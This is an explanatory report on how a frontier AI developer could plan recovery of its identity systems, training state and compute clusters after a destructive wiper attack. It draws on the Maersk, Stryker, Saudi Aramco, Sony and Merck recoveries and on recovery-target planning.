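# Recovering an AI developer and its compute clusters after a destructive cyberattack

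## What a destructive attack takes away and what has to be restored

A destructive cyberattack is an intrusion meant to erase data or make computer systems unusable. Spies, by contrast, copy files and leave the originals in place, and most criminals want money for restoring access. The usual tool for a destructive attack is a wiper, malicious software that overwrites or deletes data so that nobody can recover it from the machine. CISA and FBI's *Destructive Malware Targeting Organizations in Ukraine* (2022), a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency and the federal police, described two wipers, WhisperGate and HermeticWiper. The shipping company Maersk and the medical-device maker Stryker have had to rebuild after destructive attacks. States still use wipers. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*, reported that Sandworm, a group that Western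 agencies link to Russian military intelligence, wiped data at a grain logistics company in September 2025.

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, holds files that took months of computing to produce. Another state could gain from the loss of those files without obtaining the model, because the developer would have to spend that time again. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make roughly this point in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* about models that can automate AI research, writing that states have strong incentives to acquire such capabilities "or prevent rivals from doing so". Their draft standard drew on security staff from the leading labs, so the worry is at least mainstream there. This is still an argument about motive, and as of early December 2026, no publicly known attack has wiped a frontier developer's checkpoints, the saved states of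 a model during or after training.

The closest precedent involves smaller losses. Antipov (2026), in *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* ("Months of training, and $500,000 to recover"), reported in July that a hacking group known as JADEPUFFER had begun deliberately destroying AI models instead of ordinary data. Half a million dollars is far below the cost of a frontier training run, which suggests that the victims were smaller than frontier developers.

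### Three forms of destruction

Overwriting is the classic form of data destruction. When an operating system deletes a file, it usually removes only the pointer to the contents, and a specialist can often recover them. A wiper writes new bytes over the contents themselves. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Destruction* (2019, updated November 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists several wipers that overwrite only part of a file. WhisperGate overwrites the first megabyte. In the 2025 attacks on Poland, the wipers overwrote larger files only in part, to save time. A checkpoint's large size therefore gives it little protection. Some of its contents might be salvageable after partial damage, but a recovery plan cannot count on that.

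The second form needs no malicious program. Staff manage many machines, accounts or storage volumes at once through an administrative system called a control plane, and anyone with administrator rights there can use its ordinary delete function. MITRE ATT&CK describes intruders deleting cloud storage, databases and the machine images from which new servers start. One group in the catalogue, TeamPCP, has deleted files across whole clusters through Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Some AI developers run their training jobs on Kubernetes.

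Silent corruption is the slowest of the three forms. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Manipulation* describes intruders who insert, delete or alter stored data to influence outcomes or hide their activity. For an AI developer, that could mean altered training examples, saved model values or test results, all while systems keep running. Doing this well in a complex system would probably require special expertise and prolonged access, which makes it the least likely form for an attacker in a hurry. It is also the hardest to repair. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers protect stored data, includes a study of 19 recovery efforts. The most difficult involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after it began. Software bugs caused those cases, and corruption that an intruder deliberately hides could be even harder to detect.

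### Why payment does not bring the data back

In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and offers to sell the key. The data still exists in scrambled form, so paying might recover it. A wiper destroys the data, although it may look like ransomware on the screen. WhisperGate, for example, displays a ransom note, but the American Hospital Association told its members that the targeted data is unrecoverable even if the victim pays.

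A current example is GigaWiper, which Microsoft found while investigating wiped networks from October 2025 onwards. Microsoft's *GigaWiper anatomy of a destructive backdoor assembled from multiple malware* (2026) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting remote control of a machine, with three destructive tools built in as numbered commands. One overwrites whole physical disks and removes the records of how they are divided up. Another overwrites the Windows drive several times with different patterns. The third imitates ransomware by encrypting files and changing the wallpaper, but it leaves no ransom note and never saves the random encryption key, so even the attackers could not decrypt the files.

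GigaWiper's irreversible encryption looks deliberate rather than a programming mistake, because a separate command in the same backdoor encrypts files with a key that the operator supplies or the program stores, and can decrypt them again. Microsoft traced the fake ransomware to an older family, Crucio, and attributed both to one threat actor, but did not name a state.

The backdoor's operator can broadcast one command to every infected machine, so an office full of computers may fail together. Another command clears the Windows event logs, including the security log, so investigators will depend on logs that the company stored elsewhere. The backdoor can also take screenshots, record the screen and give the operator live control, so the intruder may have watched administrators at work before wiping anything. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older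 tools* adds that attackers install it only after they have access, and concludes that early detection and offline backups matter most.

The samples that Microsoft analysed are Windows programs, so they would hit staff laptops and a Windows-based identity system (the service that manages logins and permissions) but could not run on the Linux machines that make up most training clusters. Those clusters can still be at risk, because an intruder who controls the identity system can often reach the cluster's control plane with valid credentials.

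### What a frontier developer would need back

Thiergart and colleagues list the assets that need protection at a frontier lab: the most capable models, the research and software behind them, and the models' inputs and outputs. They want all of these kept available as well as secret, but they do not sort them by how a company could recover them, which depends on the kind of asset.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and the final weights are enough to run it. To continue an interrupted training run exactly, engineers need the full training state, which consists of the weights, the position in the training data, and the values stored by the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step).

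| Asset | Can the developer keep a copy? | If no copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Yes, but an old copy may bring back accounts that the intruder created | Staff rebuild accounts and permissions by hand |
| Passwords, access tokens, certificates | Yes, but the intruder may hold them too | The developer and its suppliers issue new ones, which they should do anyway |
| Keys that encrypt stored data | Yes | No remedy: the data under those keys is gone as well |
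| Source code | Yes, and engineers' machines often hold partial copies | Engineers rewrite it |
| Cluster software | Yes | Standard parts come from vendors again; engineers have to work out the site's own settings afresh |
| Final weights | Yes | The developer trains again, paying for the computing time twice, and gets a similar model |
| Full training state | Yes, as of the last save | The run restarts from an older checkpoint or from the beginning |
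| Training data | Yes | Mixed: collect web pages again, ask licensors to redeliver, pay people to redo labels, regenerate synthetic text |
| Evaluation and research records | Yes | Researchers rerun some experiments; the rest survives only in their memories |
| Staff laptops | Yes, for their contents | The company reinstalls or buys machines; unsaved work is gone |

Nearly everything in the table can be copied, so the damage depends mostly on whether the copies survive. A rich company can replace lost laptops quickly. It can also pay to repeat a training run, but the run will still take months and use processors that would otherwise be training the next model. Research records take up little space compared with the weights and cost almost nothing to copy, but they can't be bought back if every copy is lost. A record of failed experiments and why they failed may be worth more to a research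 team than much of its code.

If training data is lost, collecting the web pages again will not reproduce the original set, because pages change or disappear. Conversations with users, where a developer trains on them, cannot be collected again at all.

### Two targets, with an example

Planners set two limits in advance. The rebuild-time target, which engineers usually call the recovery time objective (RTO), is the longest a system may stay down. The *RTO* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, ties this limit to when the outage starts to harm the organisation's mission. The data-loss target, or recovery point objective (RPO), is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organisation can accept losing. NIST's *RPO* entry defines it as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage".

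Suppose a developer copies the full state of a training run to a separate store every six hours. Its data-loss target is six hours and its rebuild-time target is two days. The last copy captures the run as of noon on Monday, and at 17:00 an attacker wipes the cluster. Five hours of training are lost, which is within the data-loss target. Engineers get the cluster running again at 17:00 on Thursday, three days after the attack, and miss the rebuild-time target by a day. The run then has to repeat the five lost hours. By 22:00 on Thursday it is back to where it was when the attack happened, so the setback for this run is 77 hours. For a whole company, the setback is the delay until it regains the models and research pace it had before the attack.

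If each copy in the example takes an hour to finish, an attack just before the next one completes would destroy almost seven hours of work, so the six-hour schedule would miss the six-hour target.

Better-separated copies tend to be older. In Google's example, a change to a database reaches a second copy within seconds, an export to the file system takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of that file system takes hours. Restoring probably takes as long as backing up.

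An intruder's dwell time, the time spent inside before acting or being found, makes the usable copy even older. Antoniuk reported that the first break-in at the Ukrainian grain company came in July and the wiping two months later. An August backup of an infected server would have restored the intruder's backdoor along with everything else. *Data Integrity*, a project of the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), therefore calls for recovered data to be accurate, complete and free of malware. Engineers check this in an isolated recovery environment, a separate, clean set of machines and accounts where they rebuild and inspect systems before reconnecting them.

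### Why replication is not a backup

Large computing services already keep several copies of almost everything, but these mostly don't protect against an attack. High availability means that a service keeps running when a part fails, because spare parts take over. Replication automatically copies changes to a second location. Both work very well against a broken disk or a flooded building, but replication also copies deletions. AWS's *High availability is not disaster recovery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that replication can carry deletion or corruption from the first storage device to the second. Google states that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability" and expects a mistaken deletion to reach every copy before anyone can stop it.

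A backup is a separate copy of the data as it stood at a particular moment. After a deletion, engineers can load a copy made beforehand back into the working system. A developer will want both backups and continuous replication. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* explains that continuous replication loses almost no recent work but may protect less well than point-in-time backups against corruption or malicious deletion.

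An accident in Australia shows why a duplicate system is not a substitute for a backup. In May 2024 Google's cloud service deleted a private cloud belonging to the pension fund UniSuper. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google operators had left one field blank when they set up the system a year earlier, which caused it to be deleted automatically after a fixed term. The private cloud spanned two zones, and the deletion took out both. Backups in a different Google storage service survived, and the two companies' teams worked around the clock for several days to restore operations. Data Center Dynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription* also reports that the duplicate was lost and the data was restored from backups, but it says that the fund lost two "geographies" and had its backups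 with another provider. Google's account followed an internal review and is probably more reliable on these details.

Nobody was trying to destroy UniSuper's backups, but an attacker will look for them. MITRE ATT&CK records that one group, Storm-0501, has destroyed backup files along with the data, and it advises companies to store backups off the system and out of reach of the methods intruders use to delete them. Companies can do this with offline or immutable copies. An offline copy has no live connection to any network an intruder could reach. An immutable copy stays connected, but no account, including an administrator's, can alter or delete it until a set period has passed.

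## How long companies took to recover from state wiper attacks

Maersk's executives and advisers have given at least four figures for how long the company took to recover from NotPetya, the wiper that struck it on 27 June 2017: nine days, ten days, five weeks and three months. The figures mostly don't contradict one another, because each speaker measured to a different point in the recovery. A company that sets a rebuild-time target has to choose one of those points, since staff may be able to log in weeks before customers get their orders on time. Stryker and the oil company Saudi Aramco also each have an early and a late recovery date.

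### Maersk, June 2017

NotPetya came in through M.E.Doc, the standard accounting software for firms doing business in Ukraine, after the malware's makers took control of its update mechanism. The Daily Swig, a security news site, reported this from a conference talk by Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security at the time of the talk. US and Ukrainian agencies have attributed the malware to Russia. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company was probably collateral damage, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*.

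According to Powell, the malware crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. Adam Banks, who led the response, decided to shut the whole network down. The shutdown took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), a report of a talk by Banks, so it finished long after the malware had done most of its damage. A support team then checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office and found eight that worked.

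Banks said Maersk had about 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices. Snabe said staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, with 2,500 applications. By those figures, Maersk lost about a quarter of its servers and more than two-thirds of its user devices. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, which describes the consultancy's own work for Maersk, gives a higher count of more than 60,000 infected PCs.

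Maersk's worst loss was its group of about 150 domain controllers, the servers that ran Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system. The fullest narrative of the attack is Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (WIRED, 2018), and *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) reproduces an extract. According to the extract, IT staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of the domain controllers. Maersk had set the controllers to synchronise with one another, on the theory that any one could replace the rest, and nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Maersk could therefore have met a one-week data-loss target for most of its servers, but it had no backup of the system that controlled access to them.

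Maersk's only intact copy of its directory survived because a power cut in West Africa had taken a domain controller offline before the malware could reach it. WIRED puts the machine in Ghana, while Banks and Powell both put it in Lagos, Nigeria. A second extract from WIRED, in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), may explain the confusion, because it describes the drive passing through Nigeria. The Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes to the recovery team in England would have taken days, and none of the staff there had a British visa. One of them flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Banks instead remembers a 48-hour power cut in Lagos and a trip in the corporate jet.

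NotPetya attacked Windows, so Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network escaped infection. Most of the company's data and backups therefore survived, and staff had to rebuild the Windows machines around them. However, the index of what each backup contained was on an infected server. The internet-based phone system had also failed, and early in the crisis Banks sent an assistant to write down phone numbers on paper.

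#### Rebuilding the machines

Banks's most important decision in the recovery was whether to clean the infected machines or rebuild them. He said Microsoft could break the encryption on the PCs, but only one device at a time, which was impractical for tens of thousands. The other way to keep the old machines was to wait for the antivirus companies to produce a remedy. Maersk instead wiped everything and installed a clean, standard setup, which Banks estimated saved eight to ten days. Recovering Active Directory from the drive that survived because of a lucky power cut may have saved even more time, as much as another four weeks.

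Maersk then had to get the new setup to its offices. It planned to send it out on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them, so it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the files to those companies' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Sales and support teams learned to set up PCs so that the engineers could work on harder problems. Powell added that Maersk quickly put together 2,000 laptops, many of them bought in high-street shops.

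Banks had about 2,000 technology staff and said that Deloitte and IBM supplied another 10,000 people. Deloitte says that slightly more than 130 of its own staff worked on the recovery. The two figures may count different people, perhaps only specialists in Deloitte's and anyone who helped in a local office in Banks's, but the 10,000 is not a reliable figure for planning. Banks credited Maersk's openness about the attack for much of the help, which included cloud engineers lent by companies that NotPetya had not hit. Help may be scarcer when an attack hits many firms at once. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already taken at least one similar call on the day Banks phoned him.

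Meanwhile Maersk kept moving cargo. Snabe said that staff handled 80 percent of the usual volume by hand, although without the computers nobody knew what was in the containers and people had to check in person. This was a particular worry for time-sensitive medicines. The manual work probably explains how the company could go so long without its systems.

### Which of Maersk's dates to use

Maersk took nine days to restore Active Directory. This is probably the most reliable of the four figures, because it refers to a single system and Powell offered it as a criticism. He called it "not good enough" and said the target should be 24 hours.

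Snabe's ten days refer to reinstalling the servers, PCs and applications. Much of this work can happen while the directory is being recovered, since a salesperson with a USB stick can put clean software on a laptop before the directory is ready to accept it. That makes it possible to finish everything just one day after recovering the directory. Ten days still looks like an underestimate, because WIRED reports that Maersk began giving most of its staff their computers back almost two weeks after the attack. Snabe was praising his employees when he gave the figure at the World Economic Forum, and CIO Dive reported that he also said such a job would normally take six months.

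Deloitte's figure of five weeks is for rebuilding the "entire technology estate", which is a bigger job than reinstalling machines and presumably includes reconnecting applications to one another. Banks's figure of three months is the time until the business was fully back online. CIO Dive reports that parts of the group's operations were disrupted until mid-August, about seven weeks after the attack.

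Victims' customers usually got partial service back within days, well before any of these dates, and normal service much later. According to WIRED, the ports could read ships' inventory files again after a few days. Online booking took several days more, and the terminals needed more than a week to work with any degree of normality.

The cost estimates are harder to reconcile. Snabe put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Deloitte describes $300 million as lost revenue, whereas Banks said the attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Banks was speaking eight years later and may have included spending on the network that Maersk built afterwards. At the lower figure, NotPetya was expensive but did not threaten the survival of a company of Maersk's size.

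### Stryker, March 2026

The attackers who hit Stryker used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service the company already had. IT staff use Intune to manage a company's laptops and phones, and it can erase them remotely. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) reported from an unnamed source that the attackers appeared to have sent this wipe command to every connected device. BleepingComputer, also relying on an unnamed source, later reported that they compromised an administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account, and erased nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC on 11 March.

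Stryker lost its laptops, and some employees, who had enrolled their own phones to read company email, lost their personal data as well. More than 5,000 workers in Ireland went home, and staff there turned to WhatsApp for news, as Maersk's staff had in 2017. A group called Handala claimed the attack as retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The security company Palo Alto Networks links Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry and has described its recent work as opportunistic and "quick and dirty".

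How many devices the attackers erased depends on who is counting:

- Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, spoke of 40,000 laptops, and separately of phones, in Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).
- BleepingComputer's source gave the figure of nearly 80,000 devices of all kinds.
- Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices.

The first two figures are consistent if the attackers erased roughly as many phones and other devices as laptops. Handala's number would amount to between three and four machines for each of Stryker's 56,000 employees, and the group had reason to exaggerate. It also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but BleepingComputer reported that investigators found no indication of that.

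#### From 11 March to 9 April

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) collects the company's notices to customers, which describe its recovery almost day by day. On 12 March Stryker said that the attack had disrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping. It could still see orders placed before the attack, but could not ship them until its systems were communicating again. By 15 March sales representatives were taking orders by hand where they could, and the company had decided to first restore the systems for customers, ordering and shipping.

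On 19 March Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some surgeries that needed patient-specific implants. Four days later it was still restoring critical production lines and plants. Whooley (2026) reports in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that electronic ordering and most manufacturing had returned by late March. Lobo said the manufacturing network returned to full operation in the week of 1 April, three weeks after the attack. Stryker formally declared its recovery on 9 April, day 29, in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), an amended notice to the US securities regulator, which also confirmed that the commercial, ordering and distribution systems were back.

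Stryker's manufacturing network was "fully operational" in early April, but production was still moving towards peak capacity, according to a company statement in NeuroNews International's *Stryker’s global manufacturing network now “fully operational” following cyberattack* (2026). Lobo told investors that Stryker had been unable to make products for almost three weeks, which created a backlog. At the end of July the company still had a large backlog of hospital beds to build, and MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Lobo expected the overall backlog to reach a manageable level only by the end of September. The backlog therefore looked likely to last more than six months, compared with about one month to restore the computers.

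#### The revised statement about malware

For the first several days Stryker repeated that it had found no malware. On 23 March it corrected this, saying that it and Palo Alto's incident-response team, Unit 42, had found a malicious file that the intruder used to run commands and hide activity inside its systems. The file could not spread. The intruder could still have done the wiping through Intune alone, as first reported, but Stryker's first search had missed a file the intruder left behind.

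Stryker also widened its description of the damage. It had told customers that the attack was contained to its internal Microsoft environment, but it wrote in its *Form 8-K* (2026), also of 23 March, that the disruption affected its corporate network "including but not limited to" that environment. By then Stryker had been restoring systems for more than a week. Its investigation was still open on 9 April, when it declared itself fully operational. Any company that rebuilds this quickly will probably reconnect machines before it knows everything the intruder did.

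Stryker also had to convince outsiders that its systems were safe. Lobo recalled that some hospitals barred its representatives for a time. On 12 March, the company said that some hospitals and software vendors might have paused data transfers from its defibrillators, which the attack had not affected. Stryker published a letter from Unit 42 to reassure them. A frontier developer's cloud providers and business customers might likewise keep their connections closed for days after the developer thinks its systems are clean.

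#### What Stryker kept, and what it lost in sales

Several of Stryker's products run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and these kept working, as did its Linux-based hospital communication systems. Some of these products came from companies that Stryker bought in 2022 and 2024, which may be why they were separate from the corporate network. One cloud product kept working even though it relied on Microsoft's identity service for logins. Hospitals already held much of the stock of orthopaedic implants, so many surgeries could go ahead while the factories were stopped.

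Stryker's first-quarter sales rose 2.6 percent from a year earlier to $6 billion, whereas the company had been reporting growth of 10 to 12 percent each quarter. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive calculated that sales, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, were about $317 million below market expectations. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5 percent, partly because of tariffs and interest costs. Stryker (2026) reported in July that growth had recovered to 9.4 percent in the second quarter, and its full-year forecast hardly changed. Most customers had waited, but an AI developer can't count on that because its customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon and its rivals will keep training in the meantime.

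### Saudi Aramco, August 2012

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, lost about 30,000 workstations on 15 August 2012 to a wiper called Shamoon. Dark Reading's *Saudi Aramco Restores Network After Shamoon Malware Attack* put this at three-quarters of the company's total. Aramco disconnected the infected PCs and shut off remote access. Within ten days, it had restored all its main internal network services, according to the company statement in The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012).

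Chris Kubecka, a security adviser who worked on the aftermath, remembers a much longer recovery. In CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), Kubecka says Aramco flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives off the production lines and paid extra to go ahead of other customers. Floods in Thailand had already made drives scarce. The company brought its system back online after five months, with a newly secured network and a larger security team.

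As at Maersk, the earlier date probably marks the return of basic network services, and the later one the point when the company had been rebuilt with better protection. But on 29 August, after the network was back, the attackers published usernames and passwords from Aramco, including the chief executive's. *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, treats this as proof that they still had access. If so, the earlier date is a poor measure of recovery, because the intruders could still enter the restored network and wipe it again.

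Aramco lost most of its office computers but kept producing oil throughout, because exploration and production ran on isolated networks. An Aramco official said in December that the attackers had wanted to stop the supply of oil and gas to Saudi and foreign markets, according to AFP's *Oil giant says August cyber attack targeted all Saudi* (2012). Of all the separations in these cases, this one was the most valuable.

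### Sony Pictures, 2014, and Merck, 2017

Sony Pictures was a smaller company than Maersk or Aramco, and parts of it stayed down for longer. In November 2014, attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea wiped its machines after stealing large amounts of email and unreleased films. Peter Elkind's *Inside the Hack of the Century* (Fortune, 2015) reported that the attack erased 3,262 of the company's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers, about half of each.

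In January 2015 Sony asked Japan's financial regulator for more time to file its quarterly results. It expected most of Sony Pictures' financial and accounting applications to stay out of use until early February, about ten weeks after the attack. It cited the amount of destruction and the need to avoid further damage by restarting too soon. Maersk's chairman said his company reinstalled more than ten times as many machines in far less time, so the number of wiped machines is a poor guide to how long recovery takes. Sony's accounting systems were presumably harder to rebuild than a laptop, and the studio had less reason to hurry because it could make films without them for a while.

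Merck, the American drug company, lost $870 million to NotPetya, according to WIRED, compared with $300 million for Maersk. At the end of July 2017, a month after the attack, Merck said in its results statement that it had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the stage that turns active ingredients into finished medicines. It was not yet producing the active ingredients in bulk. The last stages of production came back first, probably because they could use material that Merck had made before the attack. Bulk production is a long process in specialised plants, and Merck had no workaround like that of the dock workers who opened containers to see what was inside.

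### The five recoveries compared

Only Maersk's executives have explained in any detail what delayed their company's recovery. For the other four companies, the limiting step in the table is inferred from what was restored last.

| Company | Lost | Survived | First important service | Full service | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 workstations | Oil production, on isolated networks | Main internal network: 10 days | 5 months, by an adviser's account | Replacing drives and securing the network |
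| Sony Pictures, 2014 | About half its PCs and servers | The other half | No reliable public date | Financial systems: about 10 weeks, as forecast | Rebuilding business applications safely |
| Maersk, 2017 | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs, nearly all domain controllers | Linux, mainframes, storage, one domain controller | Ships' inventory files: a few days; identity system: 9 days | 5 weeks for the technology; 3 months for the business | Recovering the identity system, then the applications |
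| Merck, 2017 | Systems used in manufacturing, research and sales | Stocks of medicines and ingredients | Packaging: largely back within a month | More than a month | Restarting bulk production |
| Stryker, 2026 | About 40,000 laptops, plus phones and other devices | Separate cloud systems, products, stock in hospitals | Electronic ordering: by late March, within 3 weeks | About 4 weeks for systems; more than 6 months expected for the backlog | Restarting factories, then working through orders |

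The durations in the table are likely to be shorter than those of a typical victim, because they come from recoveries described in public, and companies that recovered well have more reason to describe them. Banks said that NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies, but only a few have published anything like a timeline. Powell noted that several large victims were less open than Maersk. Some probably did worse. SecurityWeek warned in a headline at the time that FedEx, whose Dutch delivery business TNT Express was hit, might have lost data permanently. Companies that closed would be missing from the record, and Kubecka thought that an attack on the scale of Aramco's would easily have bankrupted a smaller firm. Surveys of ransomware recoveries cover many more firms, but they deal with a different kind of attack.

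The bias may matter less for a frontier developer, which could also afford to buy hardware at a premium and hire thousands of helpers. A larger problem with the comparison is that none of these companies ran a training cluster. Most of what they rebuilt quickly was ordinary office equipment. One clean setup works on tens of thousands of laptops, and Maersk's sales staff could install it. A developer's laptops and identity system are similar enough to theirs that nine days to a month is a reasonable first guess for recovering them, provided that a usable copy of the directory survives.

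The closest comparison for the cluster itself is probably Merck's bulk production, which was still stopped after a month. Thousands of processors have to work together on one job, and few engineers know how to make them do so. Maersk could handle 80 percent of its cargo manually, but training a model has no manual substitute, so the run makes no progress while the cluster is down.

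## Setting rebuild-time targets and the order of recovery

Planners can set a rebuild-time target by estimating how long the business can do without a system and how long engineers need to rebuild it. If rebuilding would take longer than the business can do without the system, the company has to pay for a faster recovery or accept a longer outage.

### From tolerable downtime to a target

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen et al., 2010) describes the method that NIST recommends to US government agencies. Planners list the organisation's activities, ask managers how long each could stop before the damage became unacceptable (the maximum tolerable downtime), and trace which systems each activity needs. In the guide's example, a fictional agency can wait 72 hours to process invoices but only 30 to prepare a report, because after that the press would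 pick up the story.

The rebuild-time target has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime, since staff need time to redo lost work once the machines are back. Suppose a developer can tolerate losing ten days on its main training run, and its checkpoint copies are up to a day old. Engineers then have nine days to rebuild the cluster, because repeating the lost training steps could take another day.

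A longer outage does more damage, but a faster recovery needs more expensive equipment. Swanson and colleagues put the best target at the recovery time where these two costs are equal, which is only a rough rule. More precisely, a company should keep paying for faster recovery until saving another hour costs more than that hour is worth, after allowing for the chance that no attack comes. Suppose idle processors cost a developer $3 million a day, and a standby set of clean administrative machines would shorten recovery by ten days for $5 million a year. The standby set would save $30 million in an attack, so it pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above one in six a year. This estimate leaves out lost customers and the progress rivals make during the outage, which could easily cost the developer more than the idle processors.

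The guide's examples pair the most critical systems with mirrored machines and disk replication, and the least critical with tape. Replication also copies deletions, so if a company relied on those examples alone, its most critical systems would have the weakest protection against a wiper.

### The chain of dependencies

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) tells organisations to record which systems depend on which. An identity server, for instance, often has to be restored before files and messaging. Some dependencies would not appear on any network diagram, such as when an employee mails one system's output to a colleague, who types it into another system.

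At an AI developer, recovery begins with evicting the intruder, who could otherwise wipe the rebuilt systems. Engineers then need clean workstations, because typing a new password into an infected laptop reveals it to the intruder. From those workstations they rebuild the identity system, which controls access to the keys that decrypt stored data. The network comes next, followed by storage and the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. After that they can restart the training job and restore customers' access to the models.

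The hours in this example are invented, but a planner would fill in the same columns from measurements:

| Step | Waits for | Hours | Done at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict the intruder | Nothing | 72 | 72 |
| Clean workstations | Eviction | 12 | 84 |
| Identity system | Workstations | 48 | 132 |
| Keys | Identity system | 12 | 144 |
| Network | Keys | 24 | 168 |
| Storage, including copying data back | Network | 60 | 228 |
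| Scheduler | Network | 36 | 204 |
| Training job | Storage and scheduler | 48 | 276 |
| Customer service | Training job, because the same engineers do both | 24 | 300 |

The steps add up to 336 hours, but the recovery takes 300, or twelve and a half days, because one team can rebuild the scheduler while another copies the data. The longest chain of steps sets the total and runs through storage, so rebuilding the scheduler in 12 hours instead of 36 would save no time. Cutting storage to 36 hours would save a day, but cutting it further would not help because the training job would still have to wait for the scheduler.

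A planner can calculate some of these figures, such as the sixty hours needed to move 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes) over a connection of 100 gigabits per second at full speed. A company has to run tests to find others. A case study from the software vendor Quest reports that in tests at the engineering company AtkinsRéalis, recovering the directory took two to three days and restoring the whole business took up to one or two weeks. Quest says its product cut the directory recovery to about two hours. The same improvement would shorten the example recovery by 46 hours, but it would still take more than ten days. The example would take nineteen and a half days if recovering identity took nine days, as it did at Maersk, and eleven and a half if it took the 24 hours that Maersk's security chief wanted.

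Some recovery dependencies are circular. Suppose a developer encrypts the backup of its identity system and keeps the key in a digital vault, and logging in to the vault requires approval from the identity system. After a wipe, engineers need the identity system to open the vault, but they need the key in the vault to restore the identity system. A copy of the key in a physical safe would solve the problem, but somebody has to notice the circular dependency before the attack.

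The recovery plan can become inaccessible in the same way if it is stored only on the company's network. Swanson and colleagues advise keeping a copy with the backups and another at the alternate site, and training staff well enough to work without the plan for the first few hours. NIST says the recovery team also needs a way to communicate outside the normal systems, because an intruder may be reading messages there.

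### Separate targets for customers, research and training

A single rebuild-time target for the whole company would hide the choice of which systems to restore first, because customers, researchers and the main training run depend on different systems and an outage harms each of them differently.

Customer inference means running finished models to answer users' requests. It needs the final weights and some of the processors, but not the full training state. Customers may forgive an outage of a day or two and then start moving to a rival, so losses can jump suddenly. In the example, restoring customer service before the training job would bring customers back two days sooner, at hour 252 instead of 300, and delay the training job by one day, from hour 276 to 300. The gain could be larger, because the final weights are a small part of the stored data and engineers could copy them first. A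 developer whose engineers use its own models to write and debug code has another reason to restore inference first, since the models would help with the rest of the recovery. The main argument against doing so is that a public service accepts traffic from the whole internet, when the company has only just removed an intruder.

Researchers need code, records and a modest number of processors for small experiments. They can read and plan for a few days without these, but after that the delay begins to affect every future model. They are also the people most likely to notice that a restored dataset or checkpoint has been subtly altered, which is a reason to give some of them access before the main training run restarts.

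The main training run ties up the most expensive equipment, and each day it stands still delays the next model by about a day. But the loss grows steadily, without a sudden jump. The run also needs nearly everything in the chain to work, and restarting it from a corrupted checkpoint could waste weeks. The right order for most developers is probably inference, then research, then the main run. A company a few days from finishing an important model might reasonably put the run first. TechRadar's *Defining the MVC*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues for setting priorities in this way and warns companies against trying to restore everything.

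### How often companies meet their targets

The experience of Fenix24, a ransomware response firm, suggests that companies rarely recover as fast as they plan to. In September 2026, the firm published a study based on more than 500 recoveries. *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only four of more than 800 Fenix24 clients came close to their own targets of 24 to 48 hours, and only for part of their operations. None returned to full capacity until several weeks after the attack.

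Rebuilding the identity system was the main obstacle. In the study, 99.2 percent of clients had no documented plan for doing so. About six or seven companies had a plan, and none of those plans worked against a real attacker. Ninety-four percent of clients had also tied their backup systems to the same Active Directory that the attacker seized. Getting one login system clean enough to trust took roughly ten hours, and reaching a minimum working infrastructure took at least another 72. A 48-hour target was therefore impossible to meet, even without counting the time needed to restore applications.

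In 38 percent of the cases where backups survived the attack mostly intact, they still could not support the recovery. Some were too old or incomplete, and others would have taken longer to restore than a rebuild. Clients ran short of storage in 82 percent of cases, so the only place to put restored data was on disks that investigators still needed as evidence. In 38 percent of cases, the network could not carry data fast enough. A frontier developer has far more data than most of these companies and should expect both problems.

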